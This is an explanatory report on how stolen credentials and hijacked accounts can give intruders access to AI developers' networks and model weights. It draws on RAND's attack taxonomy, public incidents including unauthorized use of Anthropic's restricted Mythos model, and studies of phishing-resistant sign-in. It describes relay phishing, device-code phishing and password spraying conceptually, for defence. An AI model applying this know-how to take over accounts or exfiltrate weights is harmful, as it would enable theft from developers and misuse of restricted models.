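# Stolen credentials and hijacked accounts as routes into AI developers' networks

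## Accounts, tokens and keys in an AI developer's network

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a security key, a token or an API key (a string that lets a program use a service). Someone who steals a working credential can enter a company's network as an employee, or as a program that runs there, with the same access as the credential's owner. Every company has this problem, but AI developers have an unusual asset to protect, the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

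Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which supplies the framework described below, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about every 750 words. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies.

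Before a system serves a request, it must establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that identity is allowed what it asks for (authorisation). OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one service act for a user of another, has separate error messages for the two checks. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that a server should answer "invalid token" when a token has expired or been revoked, and "insufficient scope" when the token is valid but carries too few permissions. A stolen credential gets the thief past authentication but gives the account no new permissions, so the damage depends heavily on whose credential it is.

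### A researcher's working day

Ruth is an invented researcher at an invented AI developer. Her employer's network follows the outline in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), with a central identity service, a computing cluster, a store for secrets such as keys and passwords, and separate storage for model weights. The example adds a chat service, a code repository and a coding agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company has since reconfigured its research environment and cut back standing privileges, so the 2024 outline serves here only as a plausible design.

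**Laptop.** Ruth unlocks her laptop with a fingerprint. The fingerprint opens only this machine, so a copy would be of little use to anyone who doesn't also have the laptop. An intruder wants the passwords and sessions saved in her browser, and the files where her programs keep their keys. An infostealer is malware that copies these things from a computer. It doesn't need the fingerprint because it runs while Ruth is logged in.

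An employee signs in through the company's single sign-on page, a central login that opens many services. She types a password and touches a security key. Requiring a second proof besides the password is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). Her sign-in is phishing-resistant because a security key or passkey works only with the genuine site. Weaker second proofs, such as a code from a phone, are vulnerable to relay phishing, in which a fake site passes the victim's login to the real one and keeps the resulting session.

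After Ruth logs in, the identity service issues a session token, a string that her browser presents with each request for the rest of the day so that she doesn't have to sign in again. The token is usually kept in a browser cookie, according to NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity. For its middle level of assurance, NIST recommends limiting sessions to at most 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity. The example assumes that Ruth's employer complies.

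Within those limits, a copy of an ordinary session token works for almost anyone who has it. In an earlier edition of its guidelines, NIST acknowledged that a session secret is only one factor, even when the sign-in required two. It accepted the risk because the secrets are short-lived and travel only over protected connections. Under the current edition, a session should have the same assurance level as the sign-in that started it. So a thief who copies the token usually skips both the password and the security key, and still gets a session that counts as strongly authenticated.

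**Chat.** Ruth opens the company chat without having to log in again. The chat service sends her browser to the identity service, which finds a live session and confirms who she is. The chat service then starts its own session, so she now has two session tokens. NIST points out that sessions at the identity service and at each service behind it end independently, so logging out of one may leave the others running. How long the chat token lasts depends on the product and the company's settings, not on the 24-hour session at the identity service.

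The two tokens also give an attacker very different access. With a copy of the chat token, an attacker can read Ruth's messages, the channels she has access to, and any passwords or keys that colleagues have pasted into them. With a copy of the identity service's token, an attacker can start new sessions at other services Ruth may use, often without having to enter her password again.

**Code repository.** Ruth fetches code with a program that runs outside the browser and can't use its cookies. The program presents an access key, a long-lived string that lets a program or person use a service. API keys, storage keys and the tokens of model hubs (sites where developers publish and download models) are credentials of the same kind. Ruth created her key in the spring. It will work until its end date, if she set one, or until someone rotates it (replaces it with a new key and disables the old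 one). Anyone who can read the file where it is stored can use it, and so can anyone who receives a script she once pasted it into. The key lets Ruth read all research code but change only two projects, and a thief who used it would have the same access.

**Coding agent.** Ruth then starts a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands for her. It runs with her permissions and can access the keys on her disk. She has also let it read the chat, which makes it a connected app, a service that a user has authorised to act on another account, usually through OAuth. She approved this once, weeks ago. In Jones and Hardt's sample, such an app receives an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens.

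A token's one-hour lifetime is therefore a poor guide to how long the access lasts. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens could stay valid long after the user's session has ended and the user has left the application. It also forbids services to treat such a token alone as a sign that the user is present. The tokens in Jones and Hardt's specification are bearer tokens, which any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. If the agent's vendor keeps Ruth's tokens on its own servers, an intruder there can read her company's chat without breaking into the company's own systems.

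**Computing cluster.** To submit a training job, Ruth connects through a virtual private network, an encrypted link into the research environment. She signs in to the cluster with her single sign-on identity and receives a token that lasts a few hours. The cluster then checks her role to determine which jobs she may run.

The job will run all night, after Ruth's own sessions have expired, so it can't run as Ruth. It runs under a service account, an identity used by software instead of a person. Nobody is there overnight to touch a security key, so the job proves its identity with a key from the secrets store or with a token that the cluster issues and renews. The people who could use a copy of either are less obvious than in Ruth's case, and include colleagues who can run code inside the job and potentially the author of any software package it loads. A service account can also outlast the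 project and the person who set it up, unless someone remembers to close it.

**Stored checkpoints.** Every few hours the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training, to the weight storage. Ruth tries to open the latest one to test it, but is refused because she has no access grant, even though her identity has been verified. In OpenAI's 2024 design, access to storage that held weights required multi-party authorisation, a rule that a sensitive action needs approval from at least two people, and the grant expired after a set period. If Ruth gets a grant, a thief with her cluster token can read whatever she can until it expires, though an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, may slow the copying. After that, the token still proves her identity but no longer gives access to the checkpoints. The service account has continuous access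 because it has to write checkpoints day and night.

Weights are also kept outside Ruth's storage. RAND considered five environments: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public service that customers reach through an API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each has its own accounts and keys. An intruder who starts with a chat token, finds an access key in an old message and uses it to reach the code is already using lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised account or machine to others.

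### Signing in compared with breaking in

RAND categorizes stolen credentials separately from software exploits, in which an attacker makes a machine run commands its owner never gave. An exploit depends on a flaw that the software's maker can patch after finding it, and the attack may leave traces of a malfunction.

When an intruder uses a stolen access key, the software works as designed, so there is nothing to patch. The repository receives a valid key, checks the rights attached to it and sends the code. The log records that the key owner's account fetched a project, which is true whoever used the key. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, last revised in May 2026, intruders with legitimate access may deliberately avoid malware because that makes them harder to detect. Dormant accounts of former employees are also useful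 to intruders, since the owners aren't around to notice unusual activity. The catalogue's entry on cloud accounts covers service accounts as well as human ones.

In practice, attacks that use stolen credentials and attacks that use malware can overlap. RAND describes malicious code as a key tool for stealing credentials, and an infostealer is a form of malware. But the infostealer may run on only one computer, perhaps a home computer the company doesn't monitor, while the sign-ins that follow happen elsewhere and need no malware. Each log entry can look normal even when the overall pattern is unusual, as when Ruth's account reads forty projects in an hour.

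### RAND's map of attacks and attackers

RAND's 2024 report lists credential theft among the ways of stealing model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 distinct attack methods. They included a method if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that never became public.

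The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example)
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion

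The credential category has four vectors: social engineering (manipulating staff into helping), guessing or cracking passwords, using credentials that someone left exposed, and expanding illegitimate access that the attacker already has. RAND treats a compromised credential as either the whole attack or a step in a larger one, which need not reach the weight storage. For instance, an intruder might use an employee's account to reset the limits on how often a customer may query a model, then collect enough answers to train an imitation.

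RAND classes four of its 38 attack vectors as credential compromise, which probably understates how often account misuse would figure in a real theft. Breaking into the authority that issues credentials and forging tokens counts as undermining access control, using a vendor's access counts as a supply chain attack, and paying an employee for help counts as human intelligence. All three can end with someone using an account that the systems accept. Still, RAND says that each category can be an independent route to the weights, so strong defenses against one don't make up for a gap in another, and a company with flawless sign-in security could lose its weights through a compromised software package.

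RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation, on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
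| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

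Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" OC3. The standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5.

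The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for stolen accounts. RAND counts insiders among the threats addressed at SL3 but not at SL2, and notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. An OC2 professional with Ruth's session token is such an outsider. The attacker has a small budget, but the token gives them an employee's access, and a company that has prepared only for attackers without access may have little in place to stop them.

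RAND has since extended the framework from weights to research insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the nine categories and five attacker classes, list 44 vectors, and define a parallel set of five levels for insights. They suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

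A company can keep weights on a few servers, but insights turn up on laptops, in chat, in code and in people's heads, and some take only a few sentences to convey. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a coding assistant with broad access to the code might show restricted material to users who aren't authorized to see it. Ruth's chat token can't open any checkpoints, but it may be enough for a thief who wants to know how her team trains its models.

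## What intruders are known to have reached at AI developers

A handful of publicly known incidents show how far intruders have got inside AI developers. The most revealing about internal access was in early 2023, when an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions of the company's technology.

### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

The New York Times first reported on July 4, 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems more than a year earlier. The hacker reportedly took details about the design of OpenAI's AI technologies from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, cited two anonymous people familiar with the incident. They also said the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI.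 SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* gives OpenAI's position that the hacker had not accessed source code or customer data either.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The company didn't report the breach to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

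The Times and Reuters did not report how the hacker got in, and neither did *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). A stolen password or session token would fit the published facts, but so would a flaw in the messaging software or a badly configured server. The case therefore doesn't prove that anyone stole a credential, though it does show what an intruder can get from internal access.

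The intruder got roughly what a thief with Ruth's chat token would get. Nobody has published how detailed the forum posts were, so it's hard to say how much they would have helped a competitor. If OpenAI's executives were right about the intruder, the intruder probably belonged in OC1 or OC2, RAND's classes for people working alone, but OpenAI hasn't published its grounds for that belief.

Some OpenAI employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology, and began to question how seriously it took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him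 of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated.

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had made since, including his "characterizations of our security", according to OpenAI's statement as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

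The breach partly supports Aschenbrenner. If one private individual could reach the company's technical discussions, a state agency with far more people and money could presumably do so too. But the intruder apparently did not reach the systems that hold the models, which may have been much better protected than the forum. Neither side has published an assessment that would settle how strong OpenAI's defences were in 2023.

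### Phishing of AI staff and policy experts

OpenAI has disclosed more about an attack that failed. In May 2024, a source it considered credible warned the company that a suspected China-based group was emailing some of its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group, describes how the senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed support and attached malware that would have given them control of the recipient's computer. Fortune (2024) covered the disclosure on October 9, 2024.

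Proofpoint, an email security company, had described what looks like the same campaign in May. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), Proofpoint found that the emails went to fewer than ten people, all tied to one leading US AI organisation that Proofpoint did not name.

The emails were meant to take over employees' computers rather than collect passwords directly, since they contained no fake login page. The result may have been much the same, because someone who controls an employee's computer can usually copy the login sessions and keys on it. OpenAI says its controls blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The group also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which those controls didn't cover. OpenAI says the attempts failed, but it doesn't explain what stopped the emails to personal addresses.

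On October 1, 2026, Proofpoint made public a phishing campaign that targeted logins. Proofpoint calls the group behind it TA419 and considers it aligned with China. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group has been phishing staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan since at least April 2025. In July 2026 it began writing to AI policy specialists under the name of Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and it later used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist.

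The first message was a harmless invitation to collaborate, and only people who replied received a link to a relay phishing page for Microsoft 365 accounts. The password, the one-time code and Microsoft's other checks would all succeed because a real user was signing in. The group also chose the option to stay signed in, which made the stolen session last longer. Proofpoint recommended phishing-resistant sign-in, such as passkeys, and checking unexpected approaches through a separate channel.

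One target did avoid the trap by checking through a second channel. A Reuters story, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), identified him as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the email from "Parker" seemed slightly off, asked others in the field, and realised he was dealing with an impostor. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the recent campaign. Neither Mascellino nor Reuters reports that any of them lost an account.

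Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fit Chinese intelligence priorities. Beijing has long denied conducting cyberespionage. Proofpoint also thought the targeting reflected an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", so the campaign is weak evidence about attempts to steal model weights.

In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee to approach a think-tank analyst, which suggests that it expected the analyst to trust an AI developer's employee. The relay would work equally well against a developer's staff if they signed in with passwords and one-time codes.

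### Anthropic's Mythos model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. It gave access to only about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their own security first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity.

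A group of unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They also used information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The leaked material described Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess where the model was, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks and still had access when the story came out.

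Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to EM360Tech.

This was account misuse but probably not credential theft, because the contractor belonged to the group. A security key would not have helped if the contractor was willing to use it for the others. Limiting what a contractor's account can reach and monitoring how people use it could have helped. The case would probably fall under supply chain attacks or insiders in RAND's scheme.

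The word "leaked" in the headline is also misleading. The group ran the model on someone else's computers, and none of the reports describes anyone copying the weights. Anthropic or its vendor could end that kind of access by closing accounts, which would not stop someone who had a copy of the weights.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That argument is reasonable. He also said that China must already have got in, but his only support was the inference that if a random Discord group could do it, a state could.

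The potential harm from such access has grown quickly. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting a model because of the harm it could do if misused.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | How intruders got in, or tried to | Furthest point reached | Who says so |
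|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Not published | Employee forum with details of AI designs | Two anonymous people, in the New York Times article |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Emails with malware attached | None reported; corporate email filters blocked the messages | OpenAI |
| AI policy experts, 2025–2026 | Relay phishing under borrowed names | No lost account reported | Proofpoint, through Mascellino and Reuters |
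| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | A contractor's credentials and a guessed location | Use of the model in a vendor's environment | One anonymous person and documents, in Bloomberg; Anthropic confirmed only an investigation |

The four incidents above are not a complete list, which would also include malware cases at OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026. Accounts of the four incidents published up to October 2026 describe no theft of weights by any means, but this doesn't rule out publicly known thefts elsewhere. Of the four, only the Mythos case is a successful intrusion with a published route, and that route comes from press reports that Anthropic has not confirmed in detail.

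### How intrusions begin in other industries

Four incidents are too few to show which route is most common. Companies that investigate break-ins publish data on more incidents, but it covers all industries, not just AI developers.

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, which Google owns, carried out in 2025. Where Mandiant could identify the first point of entry, 32% of cases began with an exploit. Voice phishing, in which attackers talk to their victims by phone, came second with 11%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, down from 16% in 2024.

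Credentials now matter in more than the one in eleven break-ins that Mandiant lists under stolen credentials. That category typically covers cases where the first evidence is an intruder signing in with valid credentials. If investigators can trace how the victim lost them, the case may go under another heading. Many voice phishers, for instance, persuade staff to hand over a password or a help desk to reset one. Stolen credentials, voice phishing and email phishing together account for 26% of break-ins, although that somewhat overstates the role of credentials because some phishing delivers malware instead.

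Figures for first entry also don't cover what intruders do afterwards. Mandiant describes an espionage group, UNC6201, that broke in and then copied virtual machines (computers simulated in software), including ones that ran single sign-on and stored secrets. An intrusion that starts with a software flaw can therefore continue through stolen credentials.

In Mandiant's cloud cases, where intruders reached an organisation's cloud environment, exploits almost disappear. SecurityWeek reports the breakdown:

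| First point of entry | All Mandiant cases, 2025 | Cloud cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | 17% |

For an AI developer whose staff work mainly through single sign-on and cloud services, the right-hand column is probably a better guide than the left. Phishing and stolen credentials together make up 54% of cases in that column.

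Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of data from many organisations, shows a similar overall pattern. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to autumn 2025. According to Security Point Break (2026), exploits rose from 20% to 31% of first entries, while credential abuse fell to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon started to count pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) separately.

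Mandiant and Verizon both rank exploits as the most common way in for 2025, but they differ on earlier years. Mandiant has ranked exploits first for six years running, whereas Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen credentials lost first place. Mandiant counts the cases it investigates itself, while Verizon pools other people's data, so the difference may come from their samples as much as from what attackers did. Cisco Talos, another incident response team, found that phishing led in early 2026, with over a third of the cases where it could determine the entry route. These rankings vary too much to justify neglecting either software patches or account security.

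### Incidents that stay secret

OpenAI did not disclose its 2023 breach to the public because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. By the same reasoning, a company could stay silent about a theft of research secrets or even model weights, since neither necessarily contains customer data. If other developers reason similarly, the incidents most relevant to model security are the least likely to become public. Failed attacks are easier to disclose, as the SweetSpecter case suggests, and they show a company's defences at their best.

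There is some direct evidence of cases that are not on the public list. Mandiant says its 2025 investigations identified attackers who targeted companies developing AI. It gives no names or numbers, and throughout its study it removes details that could identify victims. Experts RAND interviewed also spoke of cases that never became public.

Even the victims may not know what an intruder reached. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations found the first sign of an intrusion themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases. In espionage cases, intruders had typically been inside for 122 days before anyone noticed, and one type of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they can no longer establish how the intruder got in or everything the intruder reached. A statement that a company has no evidence of wider access,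 such as Anthropic's, is therefore only as reliable as the records it is based on.

A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's weights have been stolen, and that the public would learn of one such theft in three. Hearing of no theft should then lower their estimate only to 40%. The four public incidents also can't show which route intruders use most, because the chance that a case becomes public may depend on the route. They do show that, at a minimum, someone has read a leading developer's internal technical discussions and outsiders have used a restricted model through a contractor's account.

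## Making sign-in resist phishing

Phishing and stolen credentials together started more than half of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. In any large company some employees will fall for a good enough lure, and how they sign in largely determines what they can hand over when they do. An AI developer can ask its staff for a password alone, for a password plus a second proof (a texted code, a code from an app, or a tap on a phone prompt), or for a security key or passkey.

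### What defeats each method

Attackers can guess passwords by spraying, which means trying a few common or leaked passwords on many accounts to avoid the lockout that follows repeated failures on one account. Spraying and other guessing made up 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft saw in early 2025, according to Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2025) adds that 85% of the usernames in spray attacks already appeared in known leaks, and that research and academic environments received 52% of the attempts.

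Any second factor stops most attackers who guess a password, because the password is all they have. A texted code is the weakest kind because it goes to whoever controls the phone number, and attackers sometimes persuade a mobile operator to move a number to their own SIM card. An app code avoids this because the phone computes it from a stored secret.

With push approval, the user confirms a sign-in by tapping "yes" on a phone. Someone who already has the password can trigger one prompt after another until the owner taps "yes" by mistake or to make the prompts stop. Some apps therefore make the user type in a number from the login page. That prevents absent-minded approvals, but a fake login page can show the right number too.

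Relay phishing works against all of these methods because the fake site can also ask the victim for the second proof and pass it on before it expires. Attackers no longer need much skill to do this because they can rent ready-made kits. Microsoft describes one kit, Tycoon2FA, as among the most widespread since it appeared in August 2023. It accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). By the end of June 2026, after an operation to disrupt the kit, the volume had fallen by 92%.

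Relay phishing as a whole may not have fallen as much. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a relay campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations between April 14 and 16, 2026, with emails about an invented conduct review. Technology and software companies made up 11% of the targets. Microsoft did not publish how many people lost their accounts.

### Why a security key refuses a fake site

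An app that generates codes can't see which site its user is visiting. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, point to this as the weakness that security keys remove. When Ruth signs in with her key, the exchange goes like this:

1. When Ruth first registered the key, it created two linked numbers for her employer's login site. The private one stays inside the key, and the site keeps the public one.
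2. At each sign-in, the site sends her browser a challenge, a long random value that it will accept only once.
3. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open. Neither Ruth nor the page can change this entry.
4. Ruth touches the key. It finds the private number for that address and uses it to sign the challenge and the address together.
5. The site checks the signature with the public number. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

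Now suppose Ruth is on a relay page. The attacker can fetch a challenge from the real site and pass it to her browser, but the browser gives the key the fake address, for which the key holds no private number. If the page asks for the real site's credential by name, the browser refuses because the addresses don't match. Even if faulty software produced a signature, it would cover the fake address and the real site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address without making the signature invalid. Ruth has nothing to type or read out that would help the attacker, even if the page fools her completely.

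A passkey works the same way, except that the private number is usually stored on a phone or laptop, or in a password manager, and the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. If a passkey syncs between a person's devices, its safety also depends on the account that syncs it, which could be an employee's personal one. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, told Expert Insights that a thief would have to physically take the device, but that is too strong a claim for synced passkeys. A hardware key is probably the better choice for staff who can access model weights.

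| Method | Attack that defeats it | Does a relay page work? |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Guessing, or reuse of a leaked password | Yes |
| Password and texted code | Takeover of the phone number | Yes |
| Password and app code | Relay phishing | Yes |
| Password and push approval | Repeated prompts | Yes |
| Security key | Tricking the user into authorising a device or app | No |
| Passkey | The same trick, or takeover of the account that syncs it | No |

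"Passwordless" sign-in is not necessarily phishing-resistant. A phone prompt can replace the password entirely and still be open to a relay.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

In the summer of 2022, what appears to have been the same group used nearly the same attack on Twilio, which sends text messages for other businesses, and Cloudflare, which runs network and security services. Employees at both companies received texts with links to imitations of their employer's login page.

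The attack succeeded at Twilio. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees in mid-July, and some recipients entered their credentials. The attackers used these to open internal administrative tools. Twilio discovered the intrusion on August 4 and last saw the attackers on August 9. By then, they had reached the data of 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers and added their own devices to 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for login codes.

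The attack on Cloudflare began on July 20, when at least 76 employees received texts in under a minute. Cloudflare (2022) found that someone had registered the fake site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for the company's monitoring to detect it. The page immediately sent each password to the attacker, then asked for a code, which the attacker could have used before it expired. Three employees entered their passwords.

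Cloudflare's staff had no codes to give because every application required a security key. The attacker tried to log in with the correct passwords but failed at the security key check. Cloudflare's security team got its first reports of the texts within about a minute, but the fake site stayed up for another 36 minutes. An attacker can relay a login in seconds, so fast reporting alone might not have protected the three accounts.

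The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio is not a controlled experiment. Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits with stopping the attack, and Twilio's report doesn't specify which second proof of identity its employees used. But Cloudflare's account is good evidence that the security keys themselves worked, because the attacker had valid passwords and the logs show that the key requirement blocked the sign-ins. After the attack, Twilio gave security keys to all its employees.

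The Twilio breach exposed another weakness of texted codes, which is that a company using them must also trust the delivery firm's employees not to fall for a phishing page. Okta, which sells single sign-on, relied on Twilio to deliver some of its customers' codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that the company learned on August 8 that the intruders had accessed data relevant to it, and that it moved its texts to another provider.

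### Studies of larger numbers of accounts

Doerfler and colleagues, from Google and New York University, studied over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They took lists of accounts that bots, phishers or targeted attackers had gone after, and checked the login records from February to May 2018. Google's system had asked for extra proof of identity when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers counted how often the hijacker failed to supply it.

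| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | Too few cases |
| Giving the registered phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Texted code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| App code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Phone prompt | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Both of two attacks |

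All the methods stopped bots, but they differed against human attackers. Phone prompts did better than texted codes. The researchers attribute this partly to the prompt showing the login's location and device type. About one in four targeted attempts got past texted codes. Some of those attackers were for hire, at around $750 an account, according to *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the study. That price would fit the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's lowest class of attacker.

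The perfect score for security keys deserves some caution, because an error margin of 28 points implies only about a dozen phishing attempts against accounts with keys. Even if a dozen attempts all fail, phishing's true success rate could be as high as about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Thomas and Moscicki also report that no user who relied exclusively on keys fell to targeted phishing, but they don't say how many such users there were. The way keys work, and cases like Cloudflare's, are therefore better evidence for them than these percentages.

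Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, where all six authors worked. They estimated that 0.0079% of accounts with MFA were compromised between April and September 2022, against 1.0071% of those without, and that MFA cut the risk by 99.22%. They counted the compromises that specialists had confirmed by hand, and used a random sample of accounts to estimate how many the specialists had missed.

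The size of the reduction depends heavily on the estimate of missed cases. There were 1,525 confirmed compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among a similar number without it, so the reduction would be about 91% on confirmed cases alone. Organisations that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that care from the effect of MFA.

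In a second test, more relevant to stolen credentials, Meyer and colleagues examined 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Texted codes failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's app in just under 1%. The study did not measure security keys.

Microsoft's figure of 99% is a good reason to require some form of MFA, but it's a poor guide to how well MFA stops targeted phishing. If 97% of identity attacks are password guessing, a defense that stopped every guess and nothing else would block 97% of attacks. An intruder who wants one AI developer's secrets has good reason to use the methods that such a defense wouldn't stop.

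### What a security key leaves open

The biggest gap is usually a weaker method that the same account still accepts. If Ruth can sign in with either her key or an app code, a phisher can use a relay page to request the code. In the Google study, phishers who met a request for a texted code skipped it 38% of the time to try something else. Google's system didn't let anyone who failed a challenge switch to a weaker class of proof, which also locked out some genuine users.

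Some older mail programs and other tools can send only a password, so an account that accepts sign-ins from them has no second check on those sign-ins. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) advises organisations to eliminate the legacy protocols these tools use, as well as to enforce phishing-resistant MFA.

Even an account that accepts only security keys is open to device-code phishing. Device codes let people sign in on equipment without a convenient keyboard, such as a television. The television shows a short code, and its owner enters the code on the service's login page on a phone, then signs in. The service then sends the television tokens that give it access to the account. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, explains that in the attack, the intruder requests the code and persuades the victim to enter it on the genuine page. When the victim signs in, the service sends the tokens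 to the intruder's machine.

A security key does not prevent this attack, because the page has the right address and the key therefore signs the login request. Taiwo and Dubree (2026) note in *The New Hotness in Phishing* that the MFA prompts are also real, and that the attack often gets past conditional access policies, which are a company's rules for allowing or refusing sign-ins based on factors such as location and device.

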